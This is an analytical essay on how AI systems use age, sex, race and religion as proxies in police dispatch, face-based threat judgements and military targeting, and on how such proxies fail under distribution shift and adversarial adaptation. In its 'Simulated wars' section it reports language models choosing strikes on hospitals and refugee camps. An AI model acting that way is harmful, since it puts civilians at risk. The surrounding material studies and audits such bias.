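### The police-dispatch audit

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how urgently language models would send police to an emergency call. They wrote 15 minimal pairs, each made up of two versions of the same call. Five pairs varied religious appearance by adding a turban, hijab, kufi or Muslim name to one version. Five varied whether a person was a woman or a man. In the last five, the caller either described the suspect as a black man or did not mention race.

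Eleven models read each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, which produced 19,800 answers. The instructions told them to judge only the incident and to choose one of five levels from an American dispatch system:

1. OMEGA: no officer needed
2. ALPHA: routine follow-up
3. BRAVO: a past crime or a possible danger that nobody witnessed
4. DELTA: violence in progress or just over
5. ECHO: an immediate danger that needs specialists

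For each model, call and language, the researchers subtracted one version's average level from the other's. The table shows the average absolute difference.

| Trait | English | Mandarin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.193 |
| Sex | 0.079 | 0.154 | 0.117 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.082 |

The cue would produce a shift of 0.2 if it moved one call in five by one level. An audit in English alone would have found only about half the effect of sex seen in Mandarin.

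The shifts were concentrated in the nine ambiguous calls, such as those about an abandoned bag or a man loitering near a monument. Their average shift was 0.207, and they accounted for all 34 shifts of half a level or more. The other six calls described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, and their average shift was 0.015. The researchers seem to have grouped the calls after seeing the results, but the division makes sense because the definition of DELTA largely determines the answer for violence in progress.

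Any system that treats a trait as evidence would show this pattern, whether it relied on a prejudice or an accurate statistic. Suppose it initially assigns men a 10 per cent probability of being a threat and women 1 per cent. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises these probabilities to 53 and 9 per cent. With a ratio of 10,000, both exceed 99 per cent and the gap almost disappears. An audit that used only clear-cut cases would therefore miss most of the effect.

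Several shifts went against stereotype. A Muslim cue raised the priority of the abandoned bag by 0.385 levels in English, with nine of the eleven models moving in that direction, but it lowered the priority of the man near the monument by 0.233. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for much of this drop, lowering the priority by 1.67 levels in English and two in Mandarin. When a caller reported being followed home by a man, describing the man as black lowered the priority by 0.22 levels in English, which would have affected how long the caller waited for help. Safety training may have overcorrected for a known bias, though the audit cannot confirm that.

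The audit provides less evidence about the effect of a suspect's sex than its headline figures suggest, because it varied the suspect's sex only in the two calls about violence in progress, where almost nothing could change the models' answers. In the ambiguous calls, it varied the victim's sex, and the models tended to give female victims higher priority. The audit therefore did not test whether a loitering man seems more threatening than a loitering woman, and it did not vary age at all.

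The sample was also small, with fifteen hand-written calls and only three ambiguous calls for each trait, so a different choice of calls could have changed the ranking of the traits. The 30 runs were less informative than they sound, because they were ten variations of the caller's opening and closing words, each repeated three times with randomness turned off. In the race calls, one version described the suspect and the other did not, so the extra detail might explain part of the shift. Comparing a black man with a white man would have avoided this.

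Newer models have replaced at least five of the eleven in the audit. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.2, Google from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4, xAI from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.7, and DeepSeek from V3.2 to V4.1. The audit's figures may not hold for the new models. Among the original eleven, the average shift was eight times as large for DeepSeek V3.2 as for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, so a police force would have to test the model it planned to use. The researchers have published their calls and code for this purpose.

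### Judging threat from a face

Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed eight vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, 1,505 photographs of faces. Their nine multiple-choice legal questions included "Does this person likely pose a security threat?" and whether the person looked more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. A face cannot answer such questions, so for eight of the nine the right response was "Cannot tell". (The ninth was whether the picture contained anything that looked like a weapon.)

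GPT-5.2 gave the right response to 86 per cent of the legal questions and Llama 3.2 Vision to 7 per cent, compared with an average of 60 per cent for all eight models. On the question about a security threat, "No" counts as a wrong answer as well as "Yes", so Llama's low score does not mean that it called nearly everyone a threat. But a model that clears people by their faces makes the same kind of unsupported inference as one that accuses them.

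Differences between groups were small on average. The share of people who received a damaging answer to the legal questions differed by 1.8 percentage points between men and women, 2.1 between races and 1.2 between age groups. Small gaps can still matter when damaging answers are rare. In the hiring questions, Qwen2.5-VL gave damaging answers for 3.5 per cent of men and 0.8 per cent of women, a gap of only 2.7 points. A checkpoint that flagged travellers at those rates would stop more than four times as many men as women from equal numbers of each.

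The benchmark's results combine all the legal questions, so they do not show how sex or age affected the answer about security threats in particular. They also do not separate young men from other men. Everyone pictured was between 25 and 65, so the "young" group was aged 25 to 29. The benchmark therefore did not test how models judge teenage boys, the group whose status the American drone crew in Uruzgan misjudged.

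An earlier test, *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025), found a more consistent pattern. It measured how likely five vision-language models were to answer "yes" when asked whether a pictured person had various traits. In every model, men were more likely than average to get a "yes" on more than 60 per cent of the negative traits, and Middle Eastern people on at least 88 per cent. These figures ignore the size of each difference, so a model that was very slightly more likely to answer "yes" for a group on every negative trait would score 100 per cent.

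### Stereotypes on request

The open-ended part of FairLens asks a model whether a person looks like a threat, and also why someone might mistakenly see the person as threatening. A model that mentions race in answer to the second question may be accurately describing a common prejudice. An automated judge flagged about 13 per cent of the open-ended legal answers as biased, but that figure combines answers about the model's own judgement with answers about other people's, so it is a poor estimate of how often the models would misjudge somebody.

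Asking a model to adopt a point of view can also change its safety ratings. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (Beneduce, Lepri and Luca, 2025) had four models rate 1,530 street photographs as safe or unsafe, sometimes from the viewpoint of a particular kind of person. GPT-5.1 rated 46.5 per cent of the scenes unsafe from a woman's viewpoint and 24.5 per cent from a man's, and the other three models also rated more scenes unsafe from a woman's viewpoint. Age had no consistent effect. Compared with a young viewpoint, an elderly one raised the share of scenes GPT-5.1 rated unsafe by 11.8 percentage points and lowered the share for LLaVA, an open model, by 12.7.

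The prompt described the viewer and not anyone in the picture, so these shifts do not measure suspicion of women or elderly people. They may not reflect how women or elderly people see streets either, since the photographs came with no human ratings broken down by sex or age. The study's more useful result is that when the prompt described no viewer, the ratings matched those from the male viewpoint for 94 to 97 per cent of images. Leaving demographics out of a prompt therefore did not make the ratings neutral between viewpoints.

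Aizaz and Nguyen's experiment is more relevant to combatants, but it also had the model invent people. When the prompt mentioned the war in Gaza, Llama 3.3 made almost all the Palestinians female and almost all the Israelis male. Aizaz and Nguyen suggest that the model associates women with vulnerable civilians and men with fighters. That is possible, but they did not ask the model whether anyone was a combatant. Choosing a sex for a fictional person is very different from deciding whether a real man belongs to an armed group.

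### Simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested language models on military decisions. In each of 90 simulated crises, six fictional nations run by the same model took 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. The actions included strikes on military bases, on "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power stations, and on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

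Llama 3.1 chose civilian sites in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. These models are now old, and half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression.

Drinkall also set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, which works like a minimal pair with region as the cue. Region had no significant effect on how often the models struck civilian sites, but there were a few differences for dual-use sites. Gemini 2.5, for instance, struck them 82 per cent more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. Most other regional comparisons were not significant, but with only ten simulations per model in each region, the study could have missed sizeable differences. For example, GPT-4o struck 41 per cent more dual-use sites in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea, but this difference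 was not significant after Drinkall corrected for the number of comparisons.

The targets in these simulations were places, so the results do not show whether a model would be more likely to classify a young man than an old woman as a combatant. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that varied a person's age and sex and measured whether a model classified that person as a combatant. Such a study may exist elsewhere, and an army could have run one without publishing it.

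### Looking for sex inside a model

Testers with access to a model's internals can also look for the trait there. As the model processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Testers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a trait such as the described person's sex from these numbers. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about sex.

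The next step is to remove that information and see whether the answers change. Testers average the activations for inputs about men, do the same for women, and take the difference between the two averages as the "direction" for sex. Let u be this direction, scaled to length one, h the activations for a new input, and m the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. The edited activations are

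h′ = h − (h · u − m)u

Every input then has the same value, m, along that direction. If the average was 3 for men and −1 for women, every input is set to 1. If a model's threat scores were 12 points higher for men than for women with identical files, and the edit reduced that gap to 1 point, that would be good evidence that the model had been using the direction.

Karvonen and Marks used a version of this method on hiring. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate was enough to prevent bias. But when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of black and female applicants. Editing the directions for race and sex usually brought the difference below 1 point and always below 2.5. They had found these directions using artificial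 examples, but the edit also worked on real résumés, which suggests that the directions are fairly general. The edit mostly reduced the models' general abilities only slightly. Outsiders cannot use the method on a commercial model whose internals are secret.

A successful probe shows proxy capacity but does not prove proxy use, because the information may be present without affecting the answer. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, trained a probe that identified the sex of people in ordinary pictures with 97 per cent accuracy. They then showed four models pictures of workers whose sex was not visible. For some occupations, such as babysitter, the activations often leaned female while the answers were mostly male.

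In that study, three of the four models also nearly always described the workers neutrally, but when the researchers forced a choice of sex, the models mostly labelled the workers male. They labelled 88 to 97 per cent of the hairdressers male, although 92 per cent of American hairdressers are women. The pictures were computer-generated and showed people at work, so the rates may not apply to drone footage. But if targeting software had to label every distant figure as male or female, a similar default would label unidentifiable people as men, and a rule about military-age males could then apply to them.

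The results of an edit are also easy to misread. If most armed people in the training data were men, the direction for sex may overlap with the direction for carrying a weapon, and removing the first would also remove real evidence of a weapon. Testers can check for this by seeing whether the edit changes the model's answers about weapons when no person is mentioned. If an edit has no effect, the model may still be using sex, because it may store it in more than one place.

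### A design for a direct test

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of age and sex in combatant classification, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose an army wants to test a language model that reads a person's file and gives a score from 0 to 100 for membership of an armed group. The auditors write files about 50 different people and produce 16 versions of each, which makes 800 prompts. The versions cover every combination of two sexes, two ages and four strengths of individual evidence, and everything else in the file stays the same. The table shows invented average scores.

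| Evidence in the file | Woman, 60 | Man, 60 | Woman, 25 | Man, 25 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| One call to a known fighter | 10 | 20 | 15 | 45 | 20 |
| Three visits to a fighter's house | 40 | 50 | 45 | 70 | 15 |
| Seen firing at a patrol | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 0 |

An audit that used only the top and bottom rows would find almost nothing. The middle rows also show how the effect of the traits compares with that of the evidence. A 25-year-old man who made one call scores 45, the same as a 25-year-old woman who visited a fighter's house three times, so at that age being male raises the score as much as replacing the one call with the three visits.

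The last column measures whether being young and male has an effect beyond the separate effects of youth and sex. With one call in the file, being male adds 10 points for a 60-year-old, and being 25 rather than 60 adds 5 points for a woman. If these effects added up, a young man would score 25 points. He scores 45, so the interaction is 20 points.

Many audits instead report an interaction whenever a combination of traits fares worse than either trait alone. By that rule, the young man in the first row would count as a case because his 5 is higher than both 4 and 3, even though the effects simply add up. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, tested the rule on 150 artificial datasets that contained no interactions, and it produced an average of 66 false alarms among the 738 combinations in each. Comparing each combination with the sum of its traits' separate effects,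 and correcting for the number of tests, cut the average to 0.09. This method also found 84 per cent of the interactions planted in other datasets. When the researchers applied it to real models' ratings of the personalities of fictional Indian people, it flagged about 3 per cent of combinations. The method would also work on threat scores, although these ratings did not concern threat.

The choice of scale can create an interaction. If being male and being young each multiply the odds of membership, their points will not add up exactly, even though neither trait strengthens the other. With one call in the file, multiplying the odds would give the young man a score of about 28, still far below 45, so the interaction in this case does not depend on the scale.

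Rounding can have a similar effect. Suppose a model's underlying priorities for the four people are 2.2, 2.4, 2.4 and 2.6, with being young and being male each adding 0.2. Rounded to whole levels, they become 2, 2, 2 and 3, so only the young man moves up. Because he would get a different response as a result, auditors should record both the unrounded score and the final category.

The prompts should match how the army would use the model. Karvonen and Marks found bias that appeared only with realistic instructions, so if commanders will ask for a certain number of names per day, the audit should include that demand. Some versions should state the person's age and sex, and others should imply them through a name or photograph. Auditors should also try several wordings, because Rahul and colleagues found that rewording a prompt could reverse the direction of an interaction. They should include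 pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the day of the week, to measure how much the scores vary when nothing relevant changes. Adding a version with a 14-year-old boy would show whether the model treats him as a child or as a young man.

Finally, the auditors have to allow for the number of tests. Testing sex, age and their interaction at four strengths of evidence takes 12 tests. Repeating these for 11 models in two languages brings the total to 264. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 13 would look significant even if no model used either trait. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.02 per cent here.

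The sample size for each test is the number of files, since running the same file again adds little information. If the interaction varies across files with a standard deviation of 30 points, 50 files give a standard error of about 4.2 points. The 20-point interaction would then pass the corrected threshold, but the 15-point interaction would pass only the uncorrected threshold. With 100 files, a 15-point interaction would pass both.

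## How proxies fail when conditions change

An audit like this shows how a model behaves under test conditions. If the army uses the model in another district, or in the same district a year later, a score of 45 may mean something different even if the software is unchanged. Statisticians call this distribution shift, meaning that the data a model processes in use differ from the data used to build it.

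### Four things that can change

Let x be a person's recorded features, and let y be 1 if the person has the threat status and 0 otherwise.

- Who is present: P(x) changes, but P(y | x) stays the same. Families from a fishing town might move into a farming district, so that the software has to score people whose habits it has rarely met.
- The base rate: P(y) changes, but P(x | y) stays the same. Half the fighters might desert while the rest behave as before.
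- The link between trait and threat: P(y | x) changes by more than the base rate can explain. Civilians might start changing phones as often as fighters do.
- The definition of a threat: officials replace y with a different status, y′. They might start counting police officers as members of the armed group.

An analyst can detect a change in who is present without new labels by comparing this month's features with those in the training data. A change in the base rate shows only indirectly, in the number of people the software flags. A change in the link between the features and threat status may leave no trace, because a record of someone changing phones looks the same whether that person is a fighter or a refugee. A new definition of a threat should appear in orders if it is written down, but not in the features.

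### The same test with fewer fighters

In the invented territory, 30,000 of the 250,000 adult men are fighters. Suppose a test based on phone records catches 80 per cent of the fighters and flags 5 per cent of the other men. Later, after deaths, desertions and a ceasefire, only 5,000 fighters remain. For simplicity, the total number of men stays the same.

| | 30,000 fighters | 5,000 fighters |
|---|---|---|
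| Fighters flagged | 24,000 | 4,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 11,000 | 12,250 |
| Total flagged | 35,000 | 16,250 |
| Share of flagged men who are fighters | 69% | 25% |

The test has a likelihood ratio of 16 in both columns, so it separates fighters from civilians as well as before. But most of the men it flags are now civilians, because far fewer fighters remain. An army that is winning therefore gets a less reliable list, unless it demands stronger evidence as the war goes on. If commanders instead lowered the threshold to keep the list at 35,000 names, at most one in seven of the men on it could be fighters.

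The army could try to work out the new base rate from the number of flags. If π is the share of men who are fighters, then

share flagged = 0.8π + 0.05(1 − π)

The test now flags 6.5 per cent of all the men, which correctly gives a π of 2 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the test still flags 5 per cent of civilians. If civilians' habits changed at the same time and the test flagged 12.7 per cent of them, it would flag about 35,000 men in total, as it did at the start, but only 11 per cent of those men would be fighters.

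### Birth cohorts in Chicago

Peacetime societies also change fast enough to make a risk score inaccurate. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, used data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. The older cohort was born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger in the mid-1990s. The researchers trained models on the older cohort to predict whether the police would arrest someone between ages 17 and 24, then applied them to the younger cohort.

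The simplest model used six well-known risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. It fitted the older cohort almost perfectly but overpredicted arrests in the younger one by 89 per cent. Among people in the younger cohort with a predicted 40 per cent chance of arrest, the police arrested about 21 per cent.

More information reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The last two rows of the table cover arrests between 19 and 24, and their figures follow from the slopes the researchers report.

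| Information in the model | Overprediction for the younger cohort |
|---|---|
| Six risk factors | 89% |
| 35 features | 56% |
| Six risk factors and any arrest at 17 or 18 | 67% |
| 35 features and any arrest at 17 or 18 | 35% |

The extra features describe individuals, their families and their neighbourhoods, but much of what changed affected everyone in the younger cohort. Major types of arrest in Chicago fell by at least two-thirds between the 1990s and recent years. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the gap between cohorts about equally to changes in behaviour and in policing. A model trained only on the older cohort cannot account for either change, however much data it has about each person. Adding census data on people's neighbourhoods at three ages made no difference, and neither did leaving out drug arrests, where the police have most discretion.

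Lowering every prediction by the same amount would not have corrected the errors, because the relationships between some predictors and arrest had also changed. Having a first-generation immigrant as a caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older cohort and a higher risk in the younger one. The weight on being male hardly changed, so sex was still useful for ranking people, but a model that relied on it would have greatly overestimated the younger men's risk.

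An auditor who checked only the AUC could easily have missed the problem, because the AUC of the 35-feature model fell only from 0.73 to 0.71. But when the researchers trained the same kinds of model on the younger cohort, on average just 53 per cent of the people in an old model's riskiest quarter were also in the new model's.

The six-factor model's accuracy across racial groups in the 1990s also failed to hold twenty years later. It was almost perfectly calibrated for all three groups in the older cohort, but in the younger cohort it overpredicted arrests for every group, by between 67 and 122 per cent. The samples are too small to show that the error differed between groups, and *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, an earlier paper on the Chicago cohorts, found no significant interaction of cohort with race or gender.

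### What this means for age

Montana and colleagues compared people at the same ages, so they did not test age as an input. Their results still give a reason to distrust it, because age and year of birth are interchangeable in data from a single year. Suppose a tool's developers use cases from 2000 and find that 20-year-olds reoffend twice as often as 40-year-olds. Youth may explain the difference, or people born around 1980 may have grown up in a more violent period than those born around 1960. The developers cannot tell which, and they would add the same points to a 20-year-old's risk score either way. In 2015, the tool would add those points for people born in 1995, who may have had a much calmer childhood.

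In *Marked by Time*, Sampson (2026) argues that this research undermines the belief in stable individual propensities to commit crime, and with it the idea of timeless rules for predicting risk. The evidence against timeless rules is stronger than the evidence against stable propensities. Self-control predicted arrest about equally well in both cohorts, so something about individuals seems to persist, even if the level of risk that goes with it changes.

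The size of the error may also differ for defendants. The Chicago sample represented the city's children, most of whom never appear before a judge, and Montana and colleagues call for the same test on people already in the justice system. Some of the downward trends in arrests have since stalled or reversed, so a tool trained on a cohort with few arrests might instead underpredict arrests in the next one.

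### When civilians start to match the signature

War can cause in weeks the kind of change that took fifteen years in Chicago. Lavender may have used frequent changes of address as one sign that a man was a fighter. Suppose that before the war, 60 per cent of the territory's fighters and 5 per cent of its civilian men changed address often. The sign would have picked out 18,000 fighters and 11,000 civilian men, so 62 per cent of the men it identified would have been fighters.

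Bombing then drives most people from their homes, and 90 per cent of fighters and 80 per cent of civilian men change address often. Using frequent address changes as a proxy now flags 27,000 fighters and 176,000 civilians. Only 13 per cent of the flagged men are fighters, hardly more than the 12 per cent among all adult men.

In this example, the number of men with the sign grows from 29,000 to 203,000, which should cause alarm. But software that ranked people and passed on only the top 29,000 would hide the increase, because officers would still receive a list of the usual length with high scores.

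Phone records also become less reliable proxies when people flee, because they may lose their phones, buy used ones or borrow a relative's. If five relatives share the only phone that still works, its records combine all their calls and journeys, and the software may score them as one unusually well-connected man. The NSA's analysts treated frequently switching a phone off as a behaviour of interest, but most phones eventually run out of charge during a power cut.

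Power cuts could also make a street full of families look empty in phone-location data, because people cannot charge their phones. According to reports cited by Human Rights Watch, the Israeli military used phone-mast data to track where people in Gaza were in real time, and this informed which weapons it could use in an area. Human Rights Watch considers such data unlikely to locate people accurately, and says that the lack of electricity for charging phones would make the errors worse.

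None of this establishes how many people Lavender misclassified because of displacement. Nobody outside the army knows which signs the software used, or whether engineers changed their weights during the war. An army could correct part of the problem by retraining its model on wartime data, but only if that data included labels for both fighters and civilians.

### A wider definition of an operative

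Widening the definition of a threat lets the software classify a person as a threat on strong evidence of a different status, whereas lowering the threshold only lets it accept weaker evidence of the same status.

An officer who spoke to the Guardian, quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*, said that the Israeli army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. The officer said these people helped the Hamas government, but "they don't really endanger soldiers". A source quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said that the number of potential targets kept changing with how strictly officers decided who counted as a Hamas operative. This could mean that they changed the threshold, the definition or both.

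The IDF denies using an AI system that identifies operatives, and says its rules require every target to meet international law's definition of a lawful target. If officers followed that rule, a wider definition of "operative" in the software would only have given them more files to reject. But according to the sources, officers checked little besides sex for junior targets, and a male police officer would have passed that check.

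A wider definition of membership need not lower the software's measured accuracy. Suppose the army in the invented territory relabels police and civil defence workers as members, and the software then flags 40,000 people. Reviewers using the new definition count 36,000 of them as members and report a positive predictive value of 90 per cent. If 12,000 of those 36,000 are police and civil defence workers, only 24,000 of the people flagged, or 60 per cent, are fighters. Both figures are correct, but only the 60 per cent figure is based on the status that matters under the law of armed conflict. Anyone who quotes an accuracy figure should therefore state the definition behind it.

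Detention records show how much two official definitions can differ. +972 Magazine's *Israeli intelligence data* reports that the Israel Prison Service described almost all the "unlawful combatants" it held as members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Yet in May 2025 a military intelligence database listed only 1,450 arrested members of the two groups' military wings, compared with about 6,000 detainees. Some of the others may have belonged to the groups in non-military roles, or the database may have been incomplete. Engineers who used detention as their label would still train a model mostly on people whom the army's own records did not list as members of an armed wing.

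### Attackers who learn the rule

Armed groups can change their habits to mislead a classification system, whereas displaced families change theirs for other reasons. Although a man cannot change his age or sex to get past a checkpoint, his organisation can send someone of a different age or sex.

*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) applied this argument to CAPS, a program that chose American air passengers for extra searches. Passengers can tell when guards search them more closely than others, so an ordinary trip reveals something about how the program rates them. Over time, a group can learn which of its members are not flagged, even if the profile stays secret.

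Chakrabarti and Strauss give an example in which guards have time to search 8 per cent of passengers closely. A program picks 6 per cent by profile and 2 per cent at random. The example assumes that a close search catches an attacker 75 per cent of the time and ordinary screening 25 per cent of the time. If a group sends an attacker who doesn't fit the profile, the guards have a 26 per cent chance of catching them. Choosing all 8 per cent at random would raise that to 29 per cent. The profile therefore makes security worse in this case, but only slightly, because ordinary screening accounts for most of the chance of catching the attacker either way.

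Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, argue that attackers may be deterred by learning whether they fit the profile. They imagine a lone attacker who will go ahead only if he has at least a 25 per cent chance of success. He has a 60 per cent chance of fitting the profile, in which case he would be searched closely and have a 15 per cent chance of success. Under ordinary screening, he would have an 80 per cent chance. If he doesn't know whether he fits the profile, his overall chance is 41 per cent, so he attacks. If he finds out first, he attacks only when he doesn't fit it, and the chance of a successful attack falls to 32 per cent.

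This answer works well for a lone attacker but less well as the group grows. If the program rates two members independently, the chance that at least one is outside the profile is 64 per cent, and the chance of a successful attack becomes 51 per cent. But the ratings may not be independent, because members of one cell often share a nationality, an age range and a travel agent. Martonosi and Barnett also point out that intelligence services may notice the connections between them.

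### How the unprofiled respond

Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, asks how profiling affects the total number of attacks. He accepts that profiling must catch more attackers at first if members of the profiled group really are more likely to attack. Afterwards, people in that group face a higher risk of detection and may attack less, while everyone else faces a lower risk and may attack more. Whether total attacks rise or fall depends on which group responds more strongly.

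Suppose a profiled group carries out 90 attacks a year and everyone else carries out 10. If profiling reduces the group's attacks by 10 per cent and doubles everyone else's, the total rises from 100 to 101. The doubling requires only ten more attacks from a much larger population. There is no general reason to expect the profiled group to respond more to profiling than everyone else does. Harcourt suggests that if religious commitment explains why the group's members attack more often, that commitment may also make them harder to deter.

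Attackers can change their methods as well as whom they recruit. After American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but Harcourt cites studies that found an increase in other attacks, including assassinations and hostage-taking. Metal detectors apply to everyone, so these studies don't directly test the effects of profiling. Harcourt found no empirical research on whether racial profiling reduces terrorism and concluded that nobody knew, which is also a reason to doubt anyone who is certain that profiling backfires.

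### Boko Haram's female bombers

The Nigerian armed group Boko Haram is a stark example of a demographic pattern breaking down. Warner and Matfess (2017), in *Exploding Stereotypes*, counted 434 bombers in reports of the group's suicide bombings between April 2011 and June 2017. At least 244 were women or girls. The reports estimated ages for 134 of the bombers, and 81 of those were children or teenagers, some as young as seven.

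Until 2014, every known Boko Haram suicide bomber was male. A model trained on those cases would have learned that women were not a threat, and testing it on the same records could not have revealed the error. In 2014, women made up more than half of the bombers whose sex was reported.

Part of the explanation is that soldiers and guards suspected women less. There were also few women in the Nigerian security forces, and custom made it unacceptable for men to search women's bodies. But profiling was probably not the only reason for the change. Warner and Matfess also mention the worldwide attention that followed the kidnapping of schoolgirls from Chibok in April 2014, and a defector told them that using women "allows you to save your men". The clearest evidence of adaptation is that some male bombers dressed as women. One of them, wearing a full veil, killed 15 people at a checkpoint outside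 a market in Chad's capital in July 2015.

ADF Magazine (2026) quotes an analyst saying that Boko Haram forced abducted women and girls into many of these bombing missions, often without their fully knowing what they were carrying. Some of them stopped before reaching their targets and told guards about the bombs. A rule that treated any suspicious girl as an attacker would have led guards to kill some of those trying to surrender.

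Suspicion then spread to women in general. Residents of Maiduguri, the largest city in the area, told Matfess that a vigilante force had at times kept women off the streets between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m., and some bus drivers were reluctant to carry them. Being a woman was a very weak proxy for being a bomber. If women are half the population and between 56 and 72 per cent of bombers, depending on how one counts the bombers of unknown sex, the likelihood ratio for being a woman is between 1.1 and 1.4. Even if all 244 female bombers had come from one city with 500,000 women, fewer than one woman in 2,000 there would have been a bomber. The curfew could do little to prevent attacks, because the women mostly attacked crowded places at busy times.

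### When profiling still helps

An organisation with many recruits can manipulate age and sex more easily than behaviour, because it can choose whom to send. The reverse is true for individuals such as a man who plans to overstay his visa or a violent former husband, who cannot send a substitute. A lone attacker can keep the same phone to avoid suspicion, but he cannot change his age or sex.

Harcourt also notes that the early gain from profiling is larger when the offence is common. If an offence happens every day, officials will catch more offenders before anyone adjusts. A group that attacks once in several years has plenty of time to choose someone outside the profile.

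The extra search must also find things that ordinary screening misses. In Martonosi and Barnett's model, if guards do no random searches, the chance of stopping an attacker is

p₁ + C(p₂ − p₁)

Here p₁ is the chance that ordinary screening catches the attacker, p₂ the chance that a close search does, and C the chance that the attacker fits the profile. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, the profile does not help catch attackers, however accurate it is. With their figures of 20, 85 and 60 per cent, the guards stop 59 per cent of attackers. Raising C by 10 percentage points adds 6.5 points to that. Improving the equipment everyone passes through, so that p₁ and p₂ each rise by 10 points, adds 10. Better ordinary screening also helps catch attackers the profile misses.

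A profile is most defensible as a temporary way to direct searches that do little harm, alongside good screening for everyone and some random searches. Even these conditions do not justify using it to decide whom to kill. If an army attacks only people who fit the profile, an armed group has a reason to recruit people who don't, just as it does when the profile directs searches. Civilians who fit the profile cannot stop fitting it to avoid attack.

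### Testing on conditions the model has not met

Engineers usually set aside a random tenth or fifth of their cases for testing. This checks whether a model has merely memorised its training data, but the test cases come from the same places and years. A better test holds out everything from one set of conditions:

- a whole district, to imitate moving the software to a new place
- the most recent year, to imitate the passage of time
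- a whole birth cohort, as Montana and colleagues did
- everyone displaced from home, to imitate a change in civilian behaviour

Engineers should repeat this for several districts and periods, and report the worst result along with the average. In each case, they should compare false positives by age and sex, since a model's overall accuracy can hold steady while its errors become concentrated in one group. For language models, they should also make this comparison in each language, because the dispatch audit found that the effect of sex differed between English and Mandarin.

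Holdout tests can only simulate changes that already appear somewhere in the data. Holding out each year from 2011 to 2013 would not have revealed that Boko Haram would begin using women as suicide bombers in 2014. Engineers can invent cases, such as files in which a woman carries a bomb, and check whether the score responds to the bomb. That would test the model's weights but would not show how often such cases occur.

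Labels also arrive late. Researchers have to wait seven years to learn whether the police arrest a 17-year-old by age 24, and by then the next 17-year-olds belong to another cohort. Montana and colleagues suggest giving recent cases more weight and updating tools often, but the most recent complete cases are always seven years old. A shorter prediction period produces labels sooner, but the cohort bias remained when the researchers used arrests from ages 17 to 21 to predict arrests only between ages 22 and 24.

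Agencies often update their models far less frequently than the outcome labels would allow. In *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap*, an essay for Vital City, Sampson (2026) says that New York City used pretrial instruments that stayed unchanged for nearly two decades. He adds that updates alone will not be enough, because the models also need to reflect how the meaning of common risk factors changes from one cohort to the next. He is probably right, but nobody can estimate that change for a cohort whose outcomes are still unknown. Agencies could start updating their models more often now.

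### Watching a system in use

The easiest form of monitoring doesn't require labels. Each week, staff can record how common each feature is and what share of people the software flags, broken down by age, sex and district. Women and children are rarely fighters, so a sudden rise in address changes among them would be a good warning that this feature had begun to measure displacement.

Stable figures are much less reassuring, because changes can cancel out. In the earlier example, the test flagged 14 per cent of men in both situations, although 69 per cent of those flagged were fighters in one and only 11 per cent in the other. The army would have to investigate a random sample of flagged men, using evidence that the software had not used, to tell the two situations apart. Investigators would find about 137 fighters among 200 men in the first situation and 23 in the second, so even a small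 sample would be enough if its labels were accurate.

Reliable labels are hard to get in a war. An investigation may take months, and a strike can kill the man and destroy the evidence. If the army records him as a fighter because the software flagged him, the software will appear correct whether or not he was one. Retraining on such records would create the same feedback loop that patrols create in crime data. Investigators should therefore examine a random sample of flagged men, without seeing their scores, before anyone acts against them.

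Checks on flagged people cannot reveal the threats that the software misses, so officials also need to check some unflagged people at random. When the test catches 80 per cent of the fighters, about 14 in every 500 unflagged men are fighters. If the armed group learned to avoid the signs and the test caught only 40 per cent, that would rise to about 40 in every 500. The sample should include women and older people, or it would miss the change that Boko Haram made. In 1997 an American government commission recommended searching randomly selected air passengers who did not fit the profile, mainly so that no group would feel singled out, but these searches also provide information that a profile cannot.

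Random checks burden innocent people, so they are reasonable for bag searches at an airport but not for raids on homes. Random checks also reveal nothing about very rare threats. If one traveller in a million is planning an attack, an agency that searched 500 people a day for a year would most likely find nobody. Undercover testers can measure how often guards find a hidden weapon, but not how often the profile picks out a real attacker, because the testers are not attackers.

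### When to switch a system off

Because labels arrive late, an agency that waits for proof of failure will act on bad scores in the meantime. It can avoid this by deciding in advance what would suspend the system. For software that helps to choose targets, the conditions might be:

- fighting or an evacuation order displaces a large share of the population
- anyone changes the definition of a member, or lowers the threshold
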